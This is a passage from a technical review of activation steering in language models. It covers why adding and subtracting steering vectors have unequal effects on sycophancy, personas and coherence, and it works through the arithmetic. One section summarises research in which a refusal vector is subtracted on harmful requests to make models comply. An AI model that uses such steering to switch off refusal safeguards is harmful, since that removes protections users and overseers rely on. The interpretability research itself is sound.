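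### Opposite roles are not opposite signs

In Gemma, the critical roles lowered the sycophancy score by an average of about 0.6, but adding the three conformist vectors raised it by an average of only 0.03. Collaborator had a statistically significant effect in two of three runs, Pacifist in one and Peacekeeper in none.

Qwen is a poor test of this because it already agreed with users 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase. The chosen coefficients for Peacekeeper and Collaborator were also negative, so the reported results come from steering Qwen away from those roles.

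Roles with contrasting names can have vectors that point in similar directions, which helps explain why there was no mirror-image effect. In Gemma, the vector for Judge has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the vector for Peacekeeper, higher than its similarity with either of the other critical roles.

One possible reason is that every role vector includes a move away from the default assistant. Suppose we describe a role by two numbers, its distance from the default and how critical it is. A critical role might be at (2, 1) and a conformist role at (2, −1), with the default at (0, 0). Their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Subtracting the critical role's vector moves the model towards (−2, −1), which is far from the conformist role.

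If v = sceptic − default, where each term is the model's activations in that role, then −v = default − sceptic. Subtracting v moves the model away from scepticism, past its default behaviour, in a direction that need not correspond to any character. Because v isn't built from examples of gullible people, researchers who want to steer towards gullibility would do better to record the model's activations while it plays a gullible character.

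Kelkar and colleagues found that sycophancy fell as they raised the critical roles' coefficients from zero to the chosen value. Over the full range from negative to positive coefficients, however, the scores didn't always move in one direction, so subtracting a critical role doesn't simply reverse the effect of adding it.

For the Scientist and Contrarian roles, the coefficient that worked was positive for Gemma and negative for Qwen. Kelkar and colleagues chose the coefficient whose effect differed most, in the expected direction, from that of random vectors with the same coefficient. This method doesn't establish that steering toward Contrarian makes Gemma agree less but Qwen agree more, and they don't report the effect of the opposite sign for either role.

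Steering Qwen in almost any direction made it agree less. Random vectors lowered its sycophancy score by an average of 0.76 at a coefficient of +200 and by 1.10 at −200. Adding the Contrarian vector to Qwen could therefore also have lowered sycophancy, but by less than subtracting it did. The results for Gemma are more informative because random vectors lowered its score by only 0.15 to 0.22. The effects of all three main critical roles were at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the random average in Gemma, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 in Qwen.

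The role vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the CAA sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in magnitude, but steering with the main critical roles produced 68% of the CAA vector's average effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Several nearly unrelated directions can therefore make a model less sycophantic, so finding one doesn't show that sycophancy and contrarianism are opposite ends of a single axis.

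A vector can also run directly from one role to another. In a small exploratory experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a software engineer subtracted the average activation for an "honest mechanic" from that for a "car salesman" who presents flaws as features. Subtracting the resulting vector should therefore steer the model towards the mechanic.

Subtracting the vector at around layer 10 appeared to make replies dry and faithful to the facts in the prompt, including on subjects other than cars. It even disrupted personas that the prompt requested, such as a nasty recruiter who mocks every candidate. Adding the vector produced sales talk about cars, but on other subjects it tended to produce dramatic rhetoric and then incoherent text. The vector seems to have controlled how theatrical the replies were, rather than whether they were honest or cleverly misleading.

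This case is only suggestive. The vector came from five pairs of examples, and the experimenter compared it with only one random vector, classified the replies by eye, and didn't fix the random seed in most runs. The honest replies could be a new honest persona or the model's normal manner with the performance removed, and the experiment can't show which.

### What lies on the other side of the Assistant

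Steering a model away from its default character, the Assistant, might show whether that character has an opposite. Lu and colleagues tried this with 50 roles that models normally play while still identifying as an AI, such as lawyer, economist and debugger. They combined four prompts for each role with five questions about identity, such as "Who are you?"

With moderate steering, Llama 3.3 70B adopted human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma 2 27B mostly adopted nonhuman ones and Qwen 3 32B mostly human ones. For example, when prompted to be an economist, the steered Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without steering, it said that Alibaba had developed it.

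The new identity came largely from the prompt, which asked for an economist. Steering mainly weakened the Assistant identity that would otherwise have remained underneath. Suppressing one persona so that another can take over is different from producing a particular opposite.

Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose that the prompts hadn't requested, while Qwen often continued to invent a human life. In one reply, Qwen called itself C-17 and said it prayed to the god of the code. None of this is obviously the opposite of being helpful, honest and harmless.

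A negative coefficient is unlikely to produce a single opposite. The axis that Lu and colleagues used runs from the average of many roles, including pirates, poets and ghosts, to the Assistant, so its negative direction points towards that average and not towards any one role.

Their map of the roles supports this. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differ most. On the main direction, the Assistant was 3% of the total range from one extreme. On the next nine, it was at least 27% of the range from either extreme. Reversing the Assistant's position would therefore move it to the opposite extreme on the main direction and leave it near the middle on the rest, which doesn't describe a very specific character.

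The end of the axis farthest from the Assistant doesn't represent harmfulness either. When prompts already asked the models to play harmful characters, steering away from the Assistant increased harmful replies only slightly. Angel and demon characters are about equally far from the Assistant along this axis, but the demon was more likely to give harmful answers.

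## When does steering in either direction make the output incoherent?

Steering makes a model's output incoherent at either sign once the coefficient is large enough. Tests of both signs don't support the occasional claim that negative coefficients generally do more damage than positive ones. In the most detailed test, positive coefficients made the text incoherent at smaller magnitudes than negative ones did. Which sign causes incoherence first depends on the vector and partly on how researchers measure the damage.

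The claim that subtracting a steering vector damages the text more than adding it cannot hold for every vector, because swapping the positive and negative examples turns v into −v. If subtracting an extraversion vector does more damage than adding it, then adding the introversion vector built from the same replies must do more damage than subtracting it. At most, the claim could reflect which end of a trait researchers tend to call positive.

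### How researchers score damaged text

Steering can damage text in several ways, and each common measure misses some of them.

| Measure | What it scores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Whether the sentences are natural and grammatical | A well-written reply to a different question |
| Relevance | Whether the reply addresses the prompt | Broken sentences that stay on topic |
| Coherence | Whether the reply makes sense as an answer | Which kind of fault lowered the score |
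| Perplexity | How improbable the text is under the unsteered model | Repetition, which is easy to predict |
| Capability tests | Whether the model answers questions correctly | Damage that appears only in longer text |

*Steering at the Source* uses GPT-4.1-mini to score coherence from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means the text is not valid English, 50 means the answer rambles but partly makes sense, and 100 means the model clearly understood the question, even if its answer is factually wrong.

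Three people checked this judge by choosing the more coherent reply in each of 60 pairs, and they agreed with it 91.7% of the time. The comparisons were easy, because one reply in each pair had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) uses a judge that rates fluency, relevance and expression of the target concept as 0, 1 or 2. In an earlier benchmark, the same judge's ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of five human raters, about the same as the correlation between the humans (0.57). Judges therefore seem good enough to detect a collapse, but small differences in their scores may not mean much.

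Yang and colleagues combine the three ratings with a harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The overall score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a strong trait can't make up for unreadable text. For example, a reply rated 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency scores 0 overall, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

### Why trait scores mean little once the text collapses

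A judge can give a high trait score to text that no longer makes sense. *Steering at the Source* gives two examples from Qwen2.5-7B, which was instructed to show each trait and then steered further towards it. One reply is a humorous guide to recycling, and the other is defeatist advice about a missed deadline.

| Coefficient | Humour | Coherence of humorous reply | Defeatism | Coherence of defeatist reply |
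|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

At a coefficient of 2.5, the recycling guide is mostly the word "like" repeated, but it still scores 55.9 for humour. Someone who saw only the trait scores might think the model had become moderately funny. The defeatist reply scores highest for its trait when it is least coherent.

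Incoherent text is even more misleading when researchers subtract a vector. It usually shows little of any trait, so a low trait score could mean that steering suppressed the trait or that it made the reply incoherent. The lowest trait score in a series of negative coefficients may therefore come from a coefficient that produces unusable text.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the two effects by using pairs of prewritten answers, one that shows the target trait and one that shows its opposite. They define preference as the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Utility, their measure of whether the model can still do the task, depends on the answers' combined probability:

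preference = log(P(trait answer) / P(opposite answer))

utility = log(S / (1 − S)), where S = P(trait answer) + P(opposite answer)

Suppose the trait answer and its opposite each have a probability of 0.02 without steering, so preference is 0 and utility is about −3.2. If steering changes these probabilities to 0.0009 and 0.0001, preference rises to 2.2 but utility falls to −6.9. The model now strongly favours the trait answer, although it has become much less likely to give either one.

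Utility is an imperfect measure of coherence, because the combined probability would also fall if steering made the model give an equally good answer in different words.

Another solution is to count trait scores only when the text meets a quality threshold. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steers models towards seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports the best result among settings that score at least 4.5 out of 5 for fluency and format. Fluency fell at smaller coefficients for questions about causes and evidence than for the other kinds. A coefficient that keeps the output fluent for one target may therefore be too large for another, even in the same model.

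### How quickly positive steering damages text

Bas and Novak tested the most behaviours, 50, but only with positive coefficients, from 1 to 20. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15. To build each vector, they used five prompts that elicit the behaviour and five that elicit opposite or neutral behaviour, and combined each prompt with 20 questions.

Trait expression peaked at a low or moderate coefficient, but coherence and relevance fell throughout as the coefficient increased, approaching zero at the largest values. A few behaviours, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering.

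Bas and Novak found an average coherence of 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The steering averages cover all trials. If those trials include every coefficient up to 20, the averages mix usable text with incoherent text and don't show how coherent the output is at a well-chosen coefficient.

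The trait scores varied a great deal between categories.

| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In the remaining category, style and format, steering worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting.

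Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. The table fits this conclusion, but the categories ranked differently when Bas and Novak varied the coefficient. Archetypes and style then had the highest peak trait scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier. The two analyses may use different coefficients, so the table's ranking is less certain than it appears.

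The amount of data used to build a steering vector also affects when the output becomes incoherent. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked at larger coefficients before quality broke down. Bas and Novak suggest that extra examples reduce the noise in the vector. If so, part of the incoherence comes from a poor estimate of the trait direction, and better data could reduce it.

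Bas and Novak added steering vectors but never subtracted them, so their results, including the coherence score of 49.3, can't show whether negative coefficients reduce coherence more than positive ones.

Yang and colleagues also found that prompting did less damage than steering. They compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and measured 11 kinds of side effect. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than their main prompting method without causing more side effects overall. The next table gives results for English prompts on Gemma-2-2B, in points on the scale from 0 to 2. The difference-of-means vector is the kind that CAA produces. As a control, Yang and colleagues built another vector the same way but with the example labels shuffled.

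| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The shuffled vector did almost no damage. If it was about as long as the real vector, the damage from the real vector must depend on its direction as well as its length.

When prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the difference-of-means vector with the same coefficient lowered fluency by 0.58 on average, more than twice as much as in English. The gain in concept expression was almost unchanged. A coefficient that leaves text readable in one setting may therefore damage it in another, even when the gain in concept expression is similar.

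Larger and newer models have the same problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that uniform steering made Qwen3.6-27B's replies less coherent as the coefficient grew.

### What happens at both signs

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early test of both positive and negative coefficients. It used 29 features, directions that a separate network had found in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

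Accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range in both directions. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features. A test on biomedical questions and a reading of some of the model's replies gave similar results. But the study tested only nine strengths and its accuracy estimates were noisy, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between positive and negative steering.

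Xu and colleagues found that utility in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B was generally highest near a coefficient of zero, declined as the coefficient grew in either direction, and then levelled off. This held for both steering vectors and scaled changes to the model's weights. The pattern agrees with the U-shaped damage that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured on web text.

*Steering at the Source* provides the best comparison of the two signs because it scores the coherence of written replies. The study steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). Each vector was the activations under instructions to show the trait minus the activations under neutral instructions. The study tested both signs under both kinds of instruction, using 200 replies per trait in each of five runs.

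Large enough coefficients of either sign reduced coherence, but with positive coefficients it fell at smaller magnitudes and more steeply, for all six personas in both models. The common claim that negative coefficients reduce coherence sooner and more steeply was therefore wrong for these vectors.

It is uncertain how much worse positive steering is for coherence than negative steering, because the coherence score isn't fully independent of the traits. Only answers without hallucinations can score 100, so a hallucination vector can lower coherence just by working as intended. The judge may also penalise unusual styles. The humorous recycling guide in the examples was readable but scored only 78.3 for coherence, even without steering. Both problems would make positive coefficients look worse, but they can't explain replies that consist of one repeated word, so the collapse is real.

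Perplexity rose much more with positive coefficients in Llama, roughly in line with the judge's scores, but it rose by similar amounts with both signs in Qwen. The study concludes that perplexity is a poor guide to coherence. This is reasonable, since endless repetition can have low perplexity and a lively but sensible reply can have high perplexity, but it leaves the judge's scores as the main evidence for unequal damage in Qwen.

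Not all other vectors follow this pattern. In Bhandari and colleagues' personality study, some of the text steered towards the low end was less fluent. The car salesman vector behaved more like the persona vectors, because adding it produced the incoherent text.

### Small coefficients can help or harm

Weak steering sometimes improves a model's performance on an unrelated test. Yang and colleagues measured the MMLU accuracy of Gemma-2-2B at positive and negative coefficients. Some positive coefficients raised accuracy, but these gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the vector.

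They conclude that the target concept interacts with the ability being tested, since a general effect of weak disturbances would not depend on the sign. But a small enough coefficient moves almost any score in opposite directions at the two signs, whatever the vector represents. Matched random vectors might therefore also produce small gains that reverse with the sign, so such a reversal would not show a meaningful link between the concept and the ability. At larger coefficients, the U-shaped damage outweighs these gains.

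The result also concerns capability rather than coherence, and a model can become incoherent with little change in its capability scores. In *Steering at the Source*, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at coefficients where written replies had already become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether replies follow explicit instructions, fell modestly, but only after coherence had begun to fail.

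By contrast, *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that replies with the lowest coherence scores were right only 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for those with the highest. But across individual replies from two Llama models, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3, so coherence accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in accuracy.

Output length is one likely reason for the difference. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, but in a long reply each token depends on the earlier ones, so errors can accumulate. A good MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a steered model can still stay coherent in conversation.

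### Steering only a few attention heads

*Steering at the Source* argues that much of the damage to coherence comes from adding the vector to the residual stream. Every earlier layer adds to that stream, so a vector measured there may include a lot of information unrelated to the trait. The paper proposes steering only the attention heads that produce the trait.

To find these heads, the researchers computed a trait vector at the input and output of every part of every layer. The vector's direction changed sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer, they scored each head by the dot product of its contribution with the whole layer's trait vector. In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all six personas.

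They then zeroed the outputs of high-scoring heads while the model was instructed to show a trait. In Qwen, trait scores dropped sharply while coherence and MMLU accuracy remained stable. Zeroing random heads had little effect on the trait. This is good evidence that the selected heads help produce these personas and that the model can write coherent text without those heads.

To compare places to steer, the researchers calculated the strongest trait expression that steering in each place could produce while keeping coherence above a threshold, then averaged this over thresholds from 80 upwards. This is fairer than comparing places at the same coefficient, since the same coefficient can have a much stronger effect in one place than in another.

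Adding the humour vector to Qwen under neutral instructions gave a score of 17.8 with the usual method, which steers the residual stream at the end of a layer, and 60.7 when steering three attention heads instead. Steering the heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The 12 cases covered six personas, each tested on producing a trait and on suppressing it.

The benefit was not always large. The score for producing the defeatist persona in Llama rose from 40.4 to 53.8. For producing hallucinations in Llama, steering the heads scored 38.5, well below the 56.3 from steering the residual stream just after attention.

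Steering the residual stream just after attention also suppressed humour well in Llama. It scored 94.0 on the matching measure for suppression, compared with 40.7 for the usual method and 100 for the three heads. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without leaving the residual stream, so unrelated information in the stream can't be the whole explanation for the damage.

It seems that subtraction can be pushed further than addition before the text becomes incoherent. With the three heads, Llama scored 99.4 for suppressing the defeatist persona when instructed to adopt it, but 53.8 for producing the persona under neutral instructions. The comparison is inexact because the two tasks start from different instructions, and a model that stops being defeatist only has to return to its ordinary way of writing.

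Steering the heads also doesn't preserve every ability. When the researchers strengthened harmful personas, steering the heads sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. The heads may also be harder to isolate in larger models. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers found similar heads spread over several attention layers instead of concentrated in one.

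## Why are the two directions unequal?

Adding and subtracting a steering vector can have unequal effects because of how researchers built the vector, how they score the trait, or how the model processes the result. The table lists five possible causes, and several can operate at once. Experiments directly support only headroom, the room left on the scale. Support for the other four comes from formulas and related findings.

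| Cause | How to recognise it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast: the negative examples don't show the opposite trait | New negative examples change what subtraction does | Inferred from a simplified model and from differences between studies |
| Headroom: the score starts near one end of its scale | The imbalance shrinks in logits, and reverses when the score starts near the other end | Tested |
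| Normalisation: the model rescales the activation after steering | The imbalance shrinks when both signs turn the activation by the same angle | Exact formula, but inferred effect on traits |
| One-sided features: the model uses some directions only in positive amounts | Subtraction stops working as intended once those amounts reach zero | Inferred, with conflicting evidence about the features |
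| Mixed vectors: the vector also carries style or format | Matching the style of the examples reduces the imbalance | Direct signs of mixing, but inferred effect on balance |

### What the negative examples show

Subtracting a vector moves the model towards whatever the negative examples have in common. Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate the choice of negative examples with a vocabulary of three lowercase, three uppercase and three Greek letters. The positive examples are lowercase strings. The negative examples are either all uppercase, as the opposite of lowercase, or a random mixture such as half uppercase and half Greek.

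In their simplified model, each unit of α changes a letter's logit by its average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. Suppose a letter of the same kind as the preceding text is four times as likely as any other letter. The table shows the next letter's probabilities after lowercase text.

| Steering | Lowercase | Uppercase | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
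| None | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| α = −1, uppercase negatives | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| α = −1, mixed negatives | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Subtracting the vector made with uppercase negatives makes the model predict exactly what it would after uppercase text, while subtracting the one made with mixed negatives only suppresses lowercase letters, making them less likely. Both vectors raise the logits of lowercase letters at α = +1, so testing only the positive side might not reveal the difference.

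Real steering vectors vary in the same way. Bhandari and colleagues took their negative examples from the opposite end of each personality trait, while Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors run from the default assistant to a role. *Steering at the Source* used neutral negatives and describes its positive direction as leading towards behaviour unlike the model's usual output, which could explain why coherence failed sooner on the positive side. If so, the gap should be smaller for vectors built from two extremes.

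Opposed examples don't guarantee symmetric effects, however. Raj built every vector from pairs of opposed answers, but the judge's ratings of free text still changed unevenly. A negative coefficient lowered sycophancy by 0.94 points, about twice as much as a positive one raised it, while refusal fell and hallucination rose with both signs. Raj chose the coefficient for each sign separately, so the two may have differed in size. That could explain the uneven result for sycophancy, but it less naturally explains why refusal and hallucination each moved in the same direction with both signs.

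A direct test would be to build two vectors from the same positive examples, one with opposite examples as negatives and one with neutral examples, and subtract each from the model's activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built both kinds of vector for real models. But their judge recorded only whether the target concept was present, so their results can't distinguish outputs that merely lack the concept from outputs that express its opposite.

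### How much room the score has

Equal changes in logits produce unequal changes in probability unless the model starts at 50%. Suppose steering adds or subtracts 2 logits.

| Unsteered probability | After −2 logits | After +2 logits | Fall | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 28.0% | 4.3 points | 23.0 points |
| 50% | 11.9% | 88.1% | 38.1 points | 38.1 points |
| 84% | 41.5% | 97.5% | 42.5 points | 13.5 points |

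The negative side looks three times as strong as the positive side from a starting probability of 84%, but less than a fifth as strong from 5%. In both cases, the effect on probabilities has an even part, meaning a portion that is the same at both signs, while the effect on logits has none.

The best test is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make statements expressing traits it normally rejects, such as narcissism and moral nihilism. They steered it with CAA vectors and gave it prompts containing up to 128 example answers that showed the trait. The examples raised the unsteered probability of the trait answer while the vector stayed the same.

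Their formula adds the two influences:

log-odds of the trait answer = b + sα + cN^k

Log-odds means the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b, s, c and k are constants fitted to the data. The term sα doesn't depend on N, so a given coefficient α shifts the log-odds by the same amount from any starting point. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average probabilities at coefficients left out of the fitting.

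The same vector can seem to work mainly when added or mainly when subtracted, depending on the prompt. When the prompt contains few examples, the probability of the target behavior is near zero and can only rise. With more examples, it has more room to fall. Bigelow and colleagues found that with very many examples, the probability stayed near its maximum at every coefficient they tried.

The formula held only for coefficients between −3 and 3 for the three harmful personality traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two forms of nihilism. It also describes averages over questions, so many individual questions could still move the wrong way.

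Free text shows a similar pattern. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every coefficient, and a judge marked whether each reply expressed the concept. Across eleven models, the share of replies expressing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the coefficient increased. Some exceptions occurred when punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down.

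Headroom can't explain every imbalance. An S-shaped curve always rises, so it can flatten one side but can't make a trait increase at both signs of the coefficient. Headroom also can't explain an imbalance in logits, which have no upper limit. The ceiling on Qwen's agreement with users, for example, applies to the share of matching answers more than to Kelkar and colleagues' main score, a difference in log-probabilities. Gemma had room to rise on either scale, but adding the conformist roles had almost no effect.

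A judge's 0–100 scores are harder to correct because no known formula converts them into something like logits. Researchers can instead choose prompts on which the unsteered model scores near the middle of the scale.

### How normalisation changes the push

Before an attention or feed-forward block reads the residual stream, most current models rescale it. In the common version, called RMSNorm, the model divides the activation by its root mean square, which is the square root of the average of its squared numbers:

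normalised activation = (h + αv) / RMS(h + αv)

The model then multiplies each number by a fixed weight, which the example below leaves out. The divisor depends on the added steering vector, so it changes with the sign of α. For example, let h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), so the first number is the trait component.

| α | h + αv | Angle turned | Trait component after normalisation | Other component after normalisation |
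|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | (−1, 1) | 117° | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| −3 | (0, 1) | 72° | 0 | 1.41 |
| −2 | (1, 1) | 27° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | (3, 1) | 0° | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| +2 | (5, 1) | 7° | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| +4 | (7, 1) | 10° | 1.40 | 0.20 |

Adding 2v turns the activation by 7° and barely changes the normalised trait component. Subtracting 2v turns it by 27° and lowers that component by about a quarter. Subtraction also makes the normalisation divisor smaller, which more than doubles the other normalised component, even though the vector doesn't change that component directly. Subtraction can therefore amplify unrelated content in the activation.

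The larger effect at α = −2 is still only suppression, because the trait component doesn't reach zero until α = −3 and is negative only beyond that. A negative coefficient can therefore have a strong visible effect without making the trait component negative.

*Angular Steering* (2025) describes adding a vector as a rotation, because normalisation places every activation on a sphere (stretched by the fixed weights). The total rotation is always less than 180°. In the example, the activation starts 18° from the trait direction, so positive coefficients can turn it at most 18° towards that direction, and negative ones can turn it up to 162° away from it. Starting from (−3, 1) would reverse the imbalance, and starting from (0, 1) would remove it.

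The example probably exaggerates the effect in real models, where an activation has thousands of components and most of it likely lies outside the steering direction. In one experiment, Raj used pushes one-fifth as long as a typical activation. At about that ratio, adding a push of 2 to an activation of (1, 10) turns it by 11.0° and subtracting the push turns it by 11.4°, a negligible difference. Normalisation seems more likely to matter at large coefficients or for activations that already point strongly along the vector.

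The neutral point also need not be zero. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a classifier to estimate the boundary between activations with and without a trait. Suppose the boundary is at 1 and two tokens have trait components of 3 and 1.5. Subtracting 1 from both leaves them at 2 and 0.5, so only the second crosses the boundary. The paper also describes a method that reflects a token's activation across the boundary, which would move these two to −1 and 0.5. If reflection produces the opposite trait but subtracting a fixed amount does not, the fixed amount was probably too small for many tokens.

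The formula for normalisation is exact, but its contribution to the measured imbalances is inferred. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) offers a way to test it. The paper compares ordinary addition with methods that rotate every token's activation to a chosen angle, and it varies the activation's length separately. Running this comparison with both positive and negative steering would show how much of the imbalance remains when the rotations are equal.

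### What attention heads write

An attention head computes scores that determine how much it takes from each token. It also computes the content that it takes and writes to the residual stream. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) investigated whether a refusal vector acts through the scores or the content in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added the vector on harmless requests to cause refusals and subtracted it on harmful requests to cause compliance.

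At each step of the reply, they ran the model without steering, saved either the scores or the content, and substituted the saved numbers into a run with steering. In separate tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution to the content or to the feed-forward blocks. The table gives the average drop in steering success across the three models, in percentage points.

| What the researchers blocked | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
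|---|---|---|
| Changes to attention scores | 6 | 11 |
| Changes to the content that heads take | 67 | 61 |
| The vector's direct contribution to that content | 46 | 48 |
| The vector's direct contribution to feed-forward blocks | 46 | 44 |

With both positive and negative coefficients, steering works mainly by changing what attention heads output rather than where they attend. Blocking changes to the content caused a drop of 64 points, averaged over the two signs, compared with 8.83 points for blocking changes to the attention scores.

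Cheng and colleagues show that the steering vector's direct contribution through an attention head is the vector multiplied by fixed weights, then by a scaling factor that depends on normalisation and the attention scores. Apart from that factor, changing the sign of α exactly reverses the contribution, so the most direct route through attention should be nearly symmetric. Any large imbalance in logits is more likely to come from normalisation, the feed-forward blocks or changes that build up over later layers, including curvature along sharp directions.

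The feed-forward results differ by sign within single models, but not in a consistent direction. Removing the direct contribution weakened steering more under subtraction in Llama (76 points against 50) and more under addition in Qwen (60 against 33). The two signs were tested with different requests and different ways of detecting refusal, so these gaps may not come from the sign itself. The study also covers only one trait, in fairly small models.

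### Features that may have no negative side

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a list of thousands. The usual designs allow each feature only a zero or positive amount. If the model itself works this way and flattery is present at 2, subtracting 2 would remove it. Subtracting 5 would push it to −3, which matches nothing the model normally computes, and later layers might ignore this or respond in an unrelated way.

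Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, examined a corrigibility vector in Gemma 2 2B. They found that 51.2% of the features active on either set of training examples were more active on the negative examples, and concluded that a substantial part of the vector works by subtracting features.

One-sided features may weaken addition as well as subtraction. Adding the vector lowers the features of the negative examples, and subtracting it lowers those of the positive examples, so either sign can push some features below zero. The two effects might roughly balance when the positive and negative examples are opposites. The imbalance should be larger when the negative examples are neutral, because they have few distinctive features for subtraction to strengthen. Subtraction would then mostly lower trait features, many of which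 may already be at zero.

A list of features is also a poor guide to what −v represents. When Mayne and colleagues ran the corrigibility vector through the autoencoder, four of its five strongest features were also in the top five for a vector of zeros, largely because of constants built into the autoencoder. The autoencoder can also represent a negative amount of one feature as a positive amount of another. For example, one feature that was active on the negative examples had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with a feature that was rarely active on either the positive or the negative examples, and the autoencoder used the second feature instead.

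The restriction to non-negative feature activations could come from the autoencoder rather than the model. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this restriction splits two-sided concepts, such as male and female, into separate features. The usual TopK design keeps the k largest activations, while AbsTopK keeps the k with the largest absolute values. For example, if the activations are 4, −3, 1 and 0.5 and k = 2, TopK keeps 4 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 4 and −3. In one of the paper's examples, a single AbsTopK feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

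Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK generally reconstructed activations more accurately in four language models. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the reverse in the language model Pythia-160M and in a vision model, possibly because of differences in training. Even if this disagreement were resolved, we would know only how to summarise activations compactly, not how later layers respond to a negative amount.

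A more direct experiment would compare ordinary subtraction with a version that stops lowering each trait feature at zero. If both suppressed the trait equally well but ordinary subtraction did more damage, the negative feature values would be the likely cause.

### Vectors that carry more than the trait

A steering vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the humorous replies are also livelier, longer and more casual, the vector for humour will include those differences. Bhattarai and Alhanai describe this as contamination by factors that occur with the trait in the data.

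Taimeskhanov and colleagues give some direct evidence that a steering vector can mix its intended concept with others. They recorded the most likely next tokens at α = 200, where the output depends almost entirely on the vector. For joy, these included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For apathy, they included "okay", "yeah", "whatnot" and "probably", which suggest casual speech more than a lack of interest. Subtracting the apathy vector might therefore make the model formal instead of enthusiastic.

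The refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues studied also seem mixed. The words that best matched the attention heads' outputs, such as "forbidding" and "malignant", concerned both refusal and harm. One head in Gemma removed harm-related content while the others added it. Cheng and colleagues set 85–96% of the numbers in the vectors to zero and kept most of the steering effect. Much of a vector may therefore be unnecessary for the trait, although this doesn't show what the discarded part contains.

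Raj measured how much the steering vector for one behaviour shifted each of six other behaviours. The average shift was about 3.6 percentage points of probability at the most sensitive depth, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at other depths. The cosine similarity between two vectors weakly predicted the direction of the shift (a correlation of 0.29) but not its size (0.04).

When a vector mixes a trait with a style, its two directions have unequal effects if the style affects the score on only one side. Mixing alone isn't enough, because if the model and the judge both responded linearly, subtraction would reverse the trait and the style by equal amounts. Suppose adding the apathy vector raises the apathy score by 1 point through the content and another point through the casual tone. Subtracting it lowers the score by 1 point through the content, but a formal tone doesn't make a reply seem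 any less apathetic, so the changes are +2 and −1. Something similar may have happened with the car salesman vector, which seemed to control theatricality more than honesty.

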